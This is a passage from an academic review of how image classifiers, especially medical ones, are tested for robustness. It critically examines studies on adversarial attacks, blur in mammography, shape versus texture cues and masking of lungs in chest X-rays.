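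That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 8/255 figure was for attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, while the medical attacks could produce any wrong answer. When attacks aimed for a particular wrong answer, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 66.5% accuracy at 1/255 but only 3.7% at 3/255. The chest X-ray classifier was also poor. It was right on 94% of clean images, but its AUC was only 0.61, which suggests that it mostly gave the more common answer. Finlayson and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.937 with the same image collection and two labels.

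Ma and colleagues gave two reasons for the fragility. The first is that medical images have rich textures, which create large areas where the output is sensitive to small changes. The second, which they considered more important, is that networks designed for everyday photographs are too large for simple medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They inferred the second reason from plots of the loss, but comparing networks of different sizes would have tested it more directly.

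The superposition account is almost the opposite, that a network has too little room for the features it represents. Crawford and colleagues found sharp minima around adversarial bugs, which gives some support to the idea about steepness. But their results also suggest that a smoother loss would leave the fragile features in place.

Ma and colleagues also compared attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image is estimated to contribute to the output. The map highlighted the lesion in the original image, but under attack it highlighted regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. This change doesn't prove that the classifier used the wrong regions all along, because the second map describes only the altered image.

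They also found that simple detectors using the network's activations separated altered medical images from normal ones with an AUC above 0.98. This suggests that attacks put a network in an unusual state, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' view that an attack activates features in combinations that natural images never produce.

### When an attack fails

Sometimes an attack fails because its search is too weak. On Ma and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier, the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 30% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, while PGD reduced it to 0.43% at the same budget. Testing only the weaker attack would have made the classifier seem far more robust than it was.

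Even a perfect search can miss a shortcut that is large and easy to see. Suppose a chest drain is 40 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can darken the drain by four levels and brighten its surroundings by four, which still leaves a contrast of 32. A classifier that reported pneumothorax whenever it found a line with a contrast of at least 20 would withstand every such attack while ignoring the lung. Ilyas and colleagues would call the drain a robust feature.

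Adversarial training can increase reliance on such shortcuts. For example, a faint texture caused by the disease might give the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, while the presence of a drain matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients in the training set. If changing each pixel by at most four grey levels can reverse the texture but can't hide the drain, a network trained to withstand such changes does best by using the drain. At a hospital where drains are unrelated to the diagnosis, that network would be right half the time, while a network that used the texture would still be right for 95% of patients.

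*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports this effect in a simple linear model and in several photo datasets, where adversarially trained networks relied more on the background. In the linear model, the network relies on the shortcut, whatever the shortcut's scale, if the budget limits the sum of the absolute or squared changes instead of the change to each pixel. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on the same conclusion, that adversarial training can make a network less reliable under distribution shift.

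This is compatible with Mouton and colleagues' results on corrupted medical images, because a network can be robust to one kind of shift and not another. Noise and blur mainly disturb fine detail, which is different from a change in how often patients have drains.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also resist attacks because it is insensitive to changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define a type of adversarial example that captures this failure. With D for the classifier's answer and o for the answer of an ideal judge, such as a person, an altered image x* qualifies if

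$$o(x^*)\neq o(x)\quad\text{while}\quad D(x^*)=D(x)$$

To construct such images, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the class scores and the rest play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%, so it wasn't an unusually bad classifier. A gradient search produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

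Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. If a pneumothorax classifier can already predict the label from the chest drain, learning about the lung lowers its loss only slightly.

These images show the same defect that PGD exploits. An image that looks like a dog but has the scores of a cat differs from the cat photograph in visible content but not in output, while it looks much the same as the dog photograph but gets a different output. Jacobsen and colleagues themselves point out that the difference lies in the choice of starting image.

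With a small budget, though, reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied adversarially trained networks and networks mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer under any perturbation within the budget. They created perturbations within the budget that changed the class human labellers assigned to the image. The guaranteed networks had to keep their original answers, so they were wrong on the altered images. Making networks more resistant to ordinary attacks made them worse on these images.

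If an attack is allowed to change a medical scan enough to erase a faint nodule, a classifier guaranteed to give the same output under every allowed change has to ignore the nodule, so a failed attack would be a bad sign.

### Robust training and anatomy

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training leads medical networks to rely on the right anatomy. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays and on smaller sets of knee MRI and lung CT images. For 100 images of each type, they made attribution maps from the gradient of the loss at each pixel. Six radiologists rated how well each map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous).

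One version of the adversarial training used dual batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network using separate settings for normal and altered images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Training on images with random noise helped less than adversarial training. In a separate comparison on chest X-rays, one radiologist's scores averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for training with two levels of noise, and 2.14 for adversarial training. So training on more varied images doesn't fully explain the improvement.

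The gains are large, but the best average, 2.69, still falls between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation on the radiologists' scale. The maps could also improve without any change in what the network relies on. Han and colleagues show that adversarial training penalises the size of the loss gradient, and the maps display that gradient. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a cleaner gradient, and attribution maps have wider reliability problems as well.

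Han and colleagues also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the training set. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC significantly on the small MRI and CT sets, and less on the large X-ray set. With dual normalisation, they found no significant difference from non-adversarial training. But dual normalisation uses one group of settings for normal images, which preserves accuracy, and another for altered images, which provides robustness, so a hospital wouldn't necessarily get both at once. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual normalisation did about as well overall as the one trained non-adversarially, but slightly worse for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

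*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports much greater robustness with no loss of performance at finding and locating faint objects in CT images. So the loss of accuracy that Mouton and colleagues measured isn't inevitable.

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) compared gradient-based maps with the places where surgeons saw a fracture. They took six networks already trained on everyday photographs, five of them robust, and retrained only the last layer to detect broken bones. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the diagnostically important points on 69 X-rays. The last column of the table shows the share of these points that fell within the top 5% of pixels in the map. A random map would cover about 5% of them.

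| Network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 | Surgeons' points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.21% | 86.96% | 31.65% |
| Swin | 97.63% | 82.21% | 26.02% |
| NIG | 97.63% | 79.45% | 20.85% |
| Revisiting | 99.01% | 78.85% | 33.28% |
| Light | 98.62% | 69.37% | 17.47% |
| Standard | 93.48% | 0% | 10.39% |

All five robust networks covered more of the points than the standard one, but coverage didn't rise steadily with robustness among the five, and the fourth most robust had the highest coverage. The networks differ in design, and the standard one was the least accurate on normal images, so its maps may have been worse because it was worse at finding fractures. A fairer test would train the same design with and without attacks, as Han and colleagues did.

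Together, the two studies make it plausible that robust training moves a network away from patterns scattered across the image and towards visible structures. But some visible structures are shortcuts, such as a plaster cast in a fracture X-ray, which is as stable under a small perturbation as the broken bone.

### Changing the findings instead of the pixels

Pal and colleagues ask whether a classifier can fail on images that remain plausible X-rays, which a per-pixel budget doesn't test. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, try to test this by changing the clinical findings. With a radiologist's help, they defined 17 concepts, such as "mass" or "enlarged heart", and identified them in the written report for each chest X-ray. They then changed some concepts, rewrote the report to match, and used an image generator to produce a new X-ray from the text.

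Some changes stayed within a diagnosis, for example replacing one sign of fluid around the lung with another, and the classifier was supposed to keep its answer. Other changes added a sign of a second disease, and the classifier was supposed to rank both diagnoses above the rest. Averaged over seven networks, the attack succeeded on 47.3% of images with changes within a diagnosis, 88.2% of those with an added diagnosis, and 80.1% overall.

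Rafferty and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that networks with strong resistance to ordinary attacks are much less robust to clinical changes. If true, that conclusion would be a serious objection to the evidence from fractures and chest X-rays. But all seven networks had ordinary training, so the "resistant" ones were only those that did better than the others under standard attacks. The new attack also had similar overall success rates against all seven, between 76.1% and 82.2%.

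Another problem is that the generator produced whole new X-rays instead of editing the originals, and Rafferty and colleagues report no comparison with X-rays generated from unchanged reports. The networks' average AUC was between 0.65 and 0.85 on real X-rays but 0.52 to 0.55 on the generated ones, which is close to guessing. The changed findings may have caused the drop, but the generator may also have failed to draw the findings, or drawn them in a way that no real X-ray would show.

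The scoring rule inflates the 88.2% as well. A classifier that ranked the six possible labels at random would put the two required ones on top once in 15 tries, so the attack would count as successful 93% of the time. The rule is especially odd for healthy patients, whose images make up more than half of this group. After the researchers add a sign of disease, the classifier must rank both "healthy" and the disease in its top two. One that ranked pneumonia first and fluid around the lung second would count as fooled, even if the new X-ray clearly showed pneumonia.

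## Removing fine detail, shape, texture or colour

Pixel attacks and generated X-rays often change images in ways that are hard to describe. Some researchers therefore remove one well-defined kind of information from the whole image, such as fine detail or colour, and measure how much worse the answers get. Doctors can read the same altered images, so researchers can compare people and networks directly. Makino and colleagues argue that for this purpose a clearly described change is better than a realistic one. Moving a classifier to another hospital is realistic, but nobody knows exactly which information differs between the hospitals.

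### How a low-pass filter removes detail

As in the race experiments, a low-pass filter splits the image into waves, weakens the narrow ones and adds the waves back together. The filter in those experiments had a sharp cutoff, which can leave ripples beside edges (the Gibbs phenomenon). Makino and colleagues used a gradual one, which left no visible artefacts. It multiplies the strength of each wave by

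$$M(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(u,v)^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

D(u,v) is the frequency of a wave and D₀ is the cutoff, both in cycles per millimetre of breast. A wave at half the cutoff frequency keeps 88% of its strength, one at the cutoff keeps 61%, and one at twice the cutoff keeps 14%.

Measuring in millimetres matters because mammograms differ in resolution. To apply the filter, the researchers multiplied the cutoff frequency, D₀, by the image's shorter side in millimetres. If that side is 200 mm, a cutoff of 0.25 cycles per millimetre is 50 cycles across the image. They described the severity of the blur by the wavelength at the cutoff, 1/D₀, which ranged from 0.17 to 4 mm.

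The same filter can also be described as replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the wavelength λ divided by 2π. If a finding is itself a bell-shaped bright spot with standard deviation s, the filter leaves this fraction of its peak brightness:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+(\lambda/2\pi)^2}$$

| Wavelength at the cutoff | Speck, s = 0.1 mm | Mass, s = 5 mm |
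|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mm | 71% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 28% | 99.9% |
| 4 mm | 2.4% | 98% |

Strong blur therefore erases a microcalcification but barely dims a mass, though it softens the mass's edge. It also hides the thin straight lines that radiologists use to recognise an architectural distortion, a place where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape.

### Ten radiologists and five networks

In a 2022 study, Makino and colleagues asked ten radiologists to read 720 breast-screening exams, each with at least four X-rays. The exams covered 1,440 breasts: 62 with cancer, 356 with a benign finding and 1,022 without a biopsy. Each exam had nine versions, one sharp and eight blurred. The radiologists judged whether each breast contained a cancer. Each of them read every exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, so that they couldn't remember an earlier answer. The researchers also tested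 five networks, trained on sharp images, on all nine versions.

The radiologists had given only a ninth of the possible answers, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest:

$$\hat y^{(n)}_{r,s}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\Big(\sigma\big(b_g+\mu^{(n)}+\gamma_{s,g}+\nu_{r,g}\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, ŷ is reader r's answer for breast n at blur level s, with 1 for "malignant" and 0 for "not malignant". A Bernoulli variable is like a toss of a weighted coin, and the sigmoid function σ turns the sum in the brackets into the probability of a 1. The four terms are:

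- b, how readily readers call this group of lesions (g) malignant;
- μ, how suspicious this particular breast looks;
- γ, the effect of this level of blur on this group of lesions;
- ν, this reader's own tendency with this group.

If the other three terms add up to 1, the probability of "malignant" is 73%. A blur effect of −1 lowers it to 50%.

The researchers reported predictive confidence and class separability for each level of blur. Predictive confidence is the average estimate of γ. Class separability measures how far apart the answers for malignant and non-malignant breasts are. It is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For yes-or-no answers, it equals the share of malignant breasts called malignant minus the share of non-malignant breasts called malignant.

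They analysed microcalcifications separately from soft tissue lesions, a group that combined masses, architectural distortions and asymmetries (areas of denser tissue in one breast only).

| Lesions | Measure | Effect of blur on radiologists | Effect of blur on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | confidence | falls, then levels off | keeps falling |
| Microcalcifications | separability | falls under mild blur, then levels off | steady under mild blur, then falls |
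| Soft tissue | confidence | almost none | falls |
| Soft tissue | separability | almost none | falls |

Makino and colleagues conclude that radiologists and networks use different features for soft tissue lesions. They found the same pattern with two network designs, one that examines all four views together and one that zooms in on suspicious patches. The radiologists' steadiness also wasn't due to the blur being too faint to notice. Earlier research had found that radiologists can see simulated motion blur from 0.4 mm, and leaving out the three levels below that didn't change the conclusions.

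The evidence about the radiologists is weaker than the number of exams suggests, because the exams contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. The ten radiologists together gave about 33 readings of such lesions at each level of blur. The statistical model also assumes that each effect is probably close to zero unless the data indicate otherwise, and this assumption has more influence when data are scarce. The assumption can't explain the whole contrast, because the same model did detect an effect on radiologists for microcalcifications, but it could have missed a modest effect for soft tissue lesions.

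### How pooling the lesions hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues analysed the two kinds of lesion together, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen. Each figure is the drop, in percentage points, in the share of cancers found.

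| Readers | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions | Equal numbers of each | Three microcalcifications to one soft tissue lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 40 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Networks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With equal numbers of the two kinds of lesion, the radiologists and the networks appear equally sensitive to blur, even though they differ on each kind. If there are more microcalcifications, the radiologists appear more sensitive than the networks.

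Radiologists and networks read the same exams, so on a measure like this the pooled difference is a weighted average of the two subgroup differences. A difference on soft tissue lesions can cancel out only if microcalcifications show an opposite difference. The real results suggest that they do. Under mild blur, radiologists became worse at separating malignant microcalcifications from other breasts, while the networks' performance stayed about the same.

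The soft tissue group could hide further differences in the same way. The researchers combined masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions because there were too few of each to analyse alone. The group included only four malignant architectural distortions. Radiologists might well struggle to recognise these once their thin lines have faded, but four cases would hardly affect the group's average.

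### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

As with the blurred X-rays in the race experiments, the networks may have done worse because the blur removed information they needed or because they had never been trained on blurred images.

Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, compared several changes with random noise of the same overall size. They tested the same two network designs on sharp-trained networks, with these AUCs:

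| Change | Four-view network | Same network, equal noise | Zooming network | Same network, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Keep only coarse detail | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Keep only fine detail | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Shuffle 64 square patches | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Blur reduced the four-view network's performance about as much as noise did, but it reduced the zooming network's performance much less than noise did. The drop from 0.83 to 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a special dependence on fine detail. However, noise isn't a neutral comparison, because it can also hide microcalcifications.

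How much blur harms a classifier can depend on whether it saw blurred images in training. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, trained ten networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The networks misclassified about 15.3% of sharp images, and the error rate rose as the researchers blurred more of the test images. Blurring 20% of the training images largely removed this rise without noticeably reducing accuracy on sharp images. Added noise altered the images more than blur did, by a standard measure of similarity, but reduced the networks' accuracy less.

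The usual control is to train a new network on blurred images and test it at the same level of blur. With A for accuracy, or any other measure of performance, this splits the original network's loss into two parts:

$$A_{\text{orig}}(\text{sharp})-A_{\text{orig}}(\text{blurred})=\big[A_{\text{orig}}(\text{sharp})-A_{\text{new}}(\text{blurred})\big]+\big[A_{\text{new}}(\text{blurred})-A_{\text{orig}}(\text{blurred})\big]$$

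Training a new network on blurred images splits the original network's loss into two parts. The first estimates how much useful information the blur removed, and the second is the loss that retraining can recover. If the original network scores 0.90 on sharp images and 0.70 on blurred ones, and the new network scores 0.88 on blurred ones, the first part is 0.02 (0.90 − 0.88) and the second is 0.18 (0.88 − 0.70).

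Oleszkiewicz and colleagues retrained their zooming network on blurred images and still found a loss in performance, so fine detail in mammograms carries useful information. Makino and colleagues showed that this depends on the kind of lesion. For microcalcifications, retraining reduced the effect of blur only slightly, and much of the loss remained at the most severe levels. For soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks separated malignant from non-malignant cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Makino and colleagues attribute the original loss on soft tissue lesions mainly to the mismatch between sharp training images and blurred test images.

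### Why the retrained network is a different model

As in the race experiments, retraining can't show which information the original network used. Two networks could diagnose soft tissue lesions equally well on sharp images, even if one uses only a fine texture inside the lesion and the other uses only the lesion's brightness. Suppose the second network divides that brightness by the amount of fine detail in the whole image, so blurring makes its calculation wrong. Both networks would fail on blurred mammograms, and in both cases a replacement trained on blurred images could learn to use brightness correctly.

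The control gives the same result for both networks, although only one treats fine detail as a sign of cancer. Both rely on fine detail in the sense that changing it changes their output. Explaining the result as "dataset shift" therefore does not rule out reliance. A network may have relied entirely on a texture it did not need.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)* describes a related method, which removes the pixels that seem most important and retrains the network so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. The method's results also come from a network with new weights rather than the one being studied.

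In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) compared eight network designs trained on sharp photographs with the same designs trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. The more blur there was in training, the more strongly the networks' units responded to broad patterns instead of fine ones. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained with heavy blur classified it by shape much more often than networks trained only on sharp photographs, though less often than people did.

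The shift depends on how much blur the training includes. Jang and Tong found only a small shift with mild blur. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) also found that mixed training reduced the preference for texture only slightly.

### What the mammography results support

In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues took the differently shaped curves for microcalcifications as a sign that networks and radiologists use different fine detail, some of which might be a new marker of disease. In the published paper, they call the evidence inconclusive because blurring harmed the performance of both.

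The later wording seems right. There were at most 26 malignant microcalcifications, which gives the radiologists about 29 readings at each level of blur, too few to draw firm conclusions from the shape of a curve. The radiologists' curve may also have levelled off because the specks had already disappeared. Similar sensitivity doesn't show that radiologists and networks use the same features either, since the same filter can remove the different details each depends on.

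The fine detail that networks used for soft tissue lesions may come from the disease, although the preprint called it spurious because radiologists did just as well without it. Their steady performance shows only that other evidence was sufficient for them. The preprint itself says that blur obscures the borders of masses and the lines of architectural distortions, which radiologists can legitimately look at. Radiologists may even use such detail when it is visible and fall back on brightness when it isn't, which would make them behave like the OR classifier for pneumothorax.

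Makino and colleagues also examined where the relevant detail lay. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams. In each view of a breast they judged malignant, they marked up to three suspicious regions with boxes of about 250 × 250 pixels. The researchers then blurred the inside of the boxes, the outside, or the whole image, and tested the networks trained on sharp images.

For microcalcifications, mildly blurring only the regions radiologists found suspicious had about the same effect as mildly blurring the whole image, so the fine detail the networks used was mostly in those regions. As the blur became severe, the effect of blurring inside the regions levelled off, while blurring outside them kept making the networks worse. For soft tissue lesions, blurring inside the regions had a limited effect, and blurring outside them was about as harmful as blurring the whole image. The published paper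 concludes that, for these lesions, most of the detail used only by the networks lies outside the regions radiologists find suspicious.

The conclusion about soft tissue is weaker than it looks because the area outside the boxes is so much larger than the area inside. Three boxes cover at most 187,500 pixels, less than 4% of an image of 2,000 × 2,500 pixels. Blurring everything else is nearly the same as blurring the whole image, so it would be just as unfamiliar to the network. Unfamiliarity alone could produce this result, and the researchers didn't repeat the regional test with retrained networks. A fairer comparison would blur boxes of the same size elsewhere in the breast. The result for mildly blurred microcalcifications is more convincing because blurring a small area caused nearly all of the effect.

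The preprint suggested that networks rely on the borders of soft tissue lesions and radiologists on the bright interior. If so, networks would do worse in patients with dense breasts, whose tissue often hides the borders. The idea explains why blur harms only the networks, but it seems to conflict with the regional test. A radiologist's box around a suspicious mass should usually contain its border, so blurring inside the box should have done most of the harm. Both could be right if many lesions were larger than the boxes. The published paper omits the suggestion.

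### Setting shape against texture

A test can also put two kinds of evidence in conflict instead of removing one. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to create images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet photographs usually classified them by texture. This led many researchers to describe such networks as biased towards texture.

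The experiment used 1,280 such images in 16 categories and scored each network by

$$\text{shape preference}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identify three flaws in the experiment's design. The texture also carried colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the texture might have been based on those. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

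The score also doesn't reflect how accurate a network is overall. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 0.8, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network can therefore appear to rely more on shape merely because it has become worse at recognising texture.

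Kim and colleagues also found that the pictures are hard to recognise. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the type used in most of these experiments, identified only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures with all their usual categories available, and 20% and 30% with a restricted set. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape preference of 0.16 with all the categories and 0.40 with the restricted set. People had trouble too, with 88 participants agreeing fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures.

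### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, but a network can prefer texture without needing it. Suppose a network scores each animal by adding 2 points if its shape is present and 3 points if its texture is present. It always follows texture when the two conflict, so it labels a cat's shape with elephant skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2. Yet it loses no accuracy when texture is removed, because an ordinary cat's shape still scores 2 points for "cat" and 0 for any other animal.

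Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time, using two transformations for each kind. They checked the shape and texture transformations on 800 photographs by measuring how much shape and texture remained, with 1 meaning no loss.

| Target | Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffle the squares | 1.00 | 0.18 |
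| Shape | rotate each square in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Texture | bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Colour | convert to greyscale | – | – |
| Colour | swap the red, green and blue channels | – | – |

A bilateral filter smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. Like ordinary blur, it averages each pixel with its neighbours, but it gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour:

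$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|I(p)-I(q)\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)I(q)$$

Here p and q are pixel positions, I is colour, and W makes the weights add up to 1. The constant σₛ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and σ꜀ sets how quickly they fall with difference in colour.

For the main comparison, the researchers used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of the silhouette icons. Shuffling the squares of a picture divided into a 3 × 3 grid disrupted the overall outline (global shape), and using a 6 × 6 grid also broke up parts such as heads and wheels (local shape). The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

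| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Their results count against the idea that these networks can recognise little besides texture. However, ResNet-50's figures of 80% with the bilateral filter and 28% with shuffling aren't directly comparable, because the filter left about half the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have lowered the 80%.

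The choice of photographs also matters, because the researchers mostly picked ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which probably contained plenty of evidence of every kind. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average accuracy fell to only 62% of the original without texture and to 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

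Shuffling also makes images unfamiliar by leaving a grid of artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by drawing them on photographs without moving the squares. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. Moving the squares clearly lowers accuracy further, but the lines could account for more than 40% of the loss in both cases. The lines had much less effect on a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% of its accuracy with the 8 × 8 lines and 35% with full shuffling.

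Familiarity may also explain part of the improvement from modern training, which raised ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62% when local shape was removed. Modern training often pastes pieces of one image into another or erases random rectangles, which the researchers acknowledge resembles some of their tests. A network trained this way might do better on scrambled images even if it used the same features as before on normal ones.

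As with the OR classifier, removing one cue can fail to reveal that a network relies on it if another cue is enough for the right answer. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by removing two kinds of information at once from several sets of photographs. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This shows that shape is the most useful cue on its own, but not how much each cue contributes when all three are present.

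Kim and colleagues instead made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct label:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's list for picture i. A correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as ½. Shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity are separate results, so a drop in one can't be mistaken for a rise in the other.

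When the researchers converted these results into a preference, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture, almost evenly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarially trained networks had appeared strongly biased towards shape on the cue-conflict images, but the new test showed no increase in their sensitivity to either cue. The balance depends on the researchers' choice of categories, because they tested shape on objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture on others such as strawberries and brain coral.

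### Colour and texture in medical images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical image collections, using versions with 224 × 224 pixels. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and performance on unaltered images counts as 1:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

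Shuffling the image generally harmed networks trained on medical images less than it harmed those trained on everyday photographs. Smoothing away texture moderately reduced performance on tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on retinal photographs and skin lesions. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the collections, the exception being chest X-rays, which are greyscale.

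The results for the retina and skin are the least certain because those networks weren't very accurate to begin with. Averaged over categories, their accuracy was 44% for the retina and 54% for skin, compared with more than 98% for tissue slides and blood cells. When a network starts close to guessing, a small change in accuracy is a large change in relative accuracy.

The pattern also depended on the network's earlier training. Starting from weights learned on ImageNet made the blood-cell network more sensitive to shuffling and the tissue network more sensitive to smoothing. The conclusion that medical networks rely on colour is therefore too broad, even for a single network design.

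A network that depends on colour may be using relevant evidence. Dermatologists consider the colour of a skin lesion, and pathologists stain tissue so that its parts take on different colours. But the shade of a stain also varies between laboratories, so a network could learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease. Converting a slide to greyscale removes both kinds of information. Recolouring it to imitate another laboratory's stain would be a better test of whether the network relies on the laboratory's shade, because the contrast between the parts of the tissue would remain.

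## Hiding parts of the image or all of it

A mask removes all information from one part of the image, unlike a filter, which removes one kind of information throughout. Researchers usually black out the region of interest, the part that experts mark as containing the evidence for a diagnosis. If a network can still distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones, the rest of the image must contain information that predicts the disease.

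As in the filter experiments, training a new network on the masked images shows whether such a signal exists, and testing a network trained on complete images with masked ones shows whether that network can use it. Neither test quite measures reliance, because, like the OR classifier for pneumothorax, a network that can diagnose pneumonia from either the lungs or the border of the film gives the same answer when a mask hides only one of them.

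### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget and colleagues ran both experiments on PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They kept 93,203 images for which another program had drawn reliable lung outlines, and made five versions of each:

1. the complete X-ray;
2. the lungs blacked out along their outline;
3. a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
4. only the lungs visible;
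5. only the rectangle visible.

They trained networks of CheXNet's design on each version and tested them on all five. The networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, partial lung collapse and effusion (fluid around the lung).

When the training and test images had the same mask, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, including for networks that saw only images with the lungs hidden. With the whole rectangle blacked out, pneumonia had the lowest AUC of any condition, at 0.74.

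Part of this signal could come from the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam, so Sourget and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these. It reached 0.72 for effusion, 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks did better, so X-rays without lungs probably contain more information than these three facts.

The networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs, for all five conditions. On the lungs-only images, their AUC for partial collapse, effusion and pneumonia was close to 0.5 or below it. Networks trained on lungs alone could diagnose effusion, so the lungs do contain information about that condition. Sourget and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts, but the unfamiliar black surround may partly explain the poor results on lungs-only images. The networks' activations also changed most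 on these images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to those for the complete X-ray, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs.

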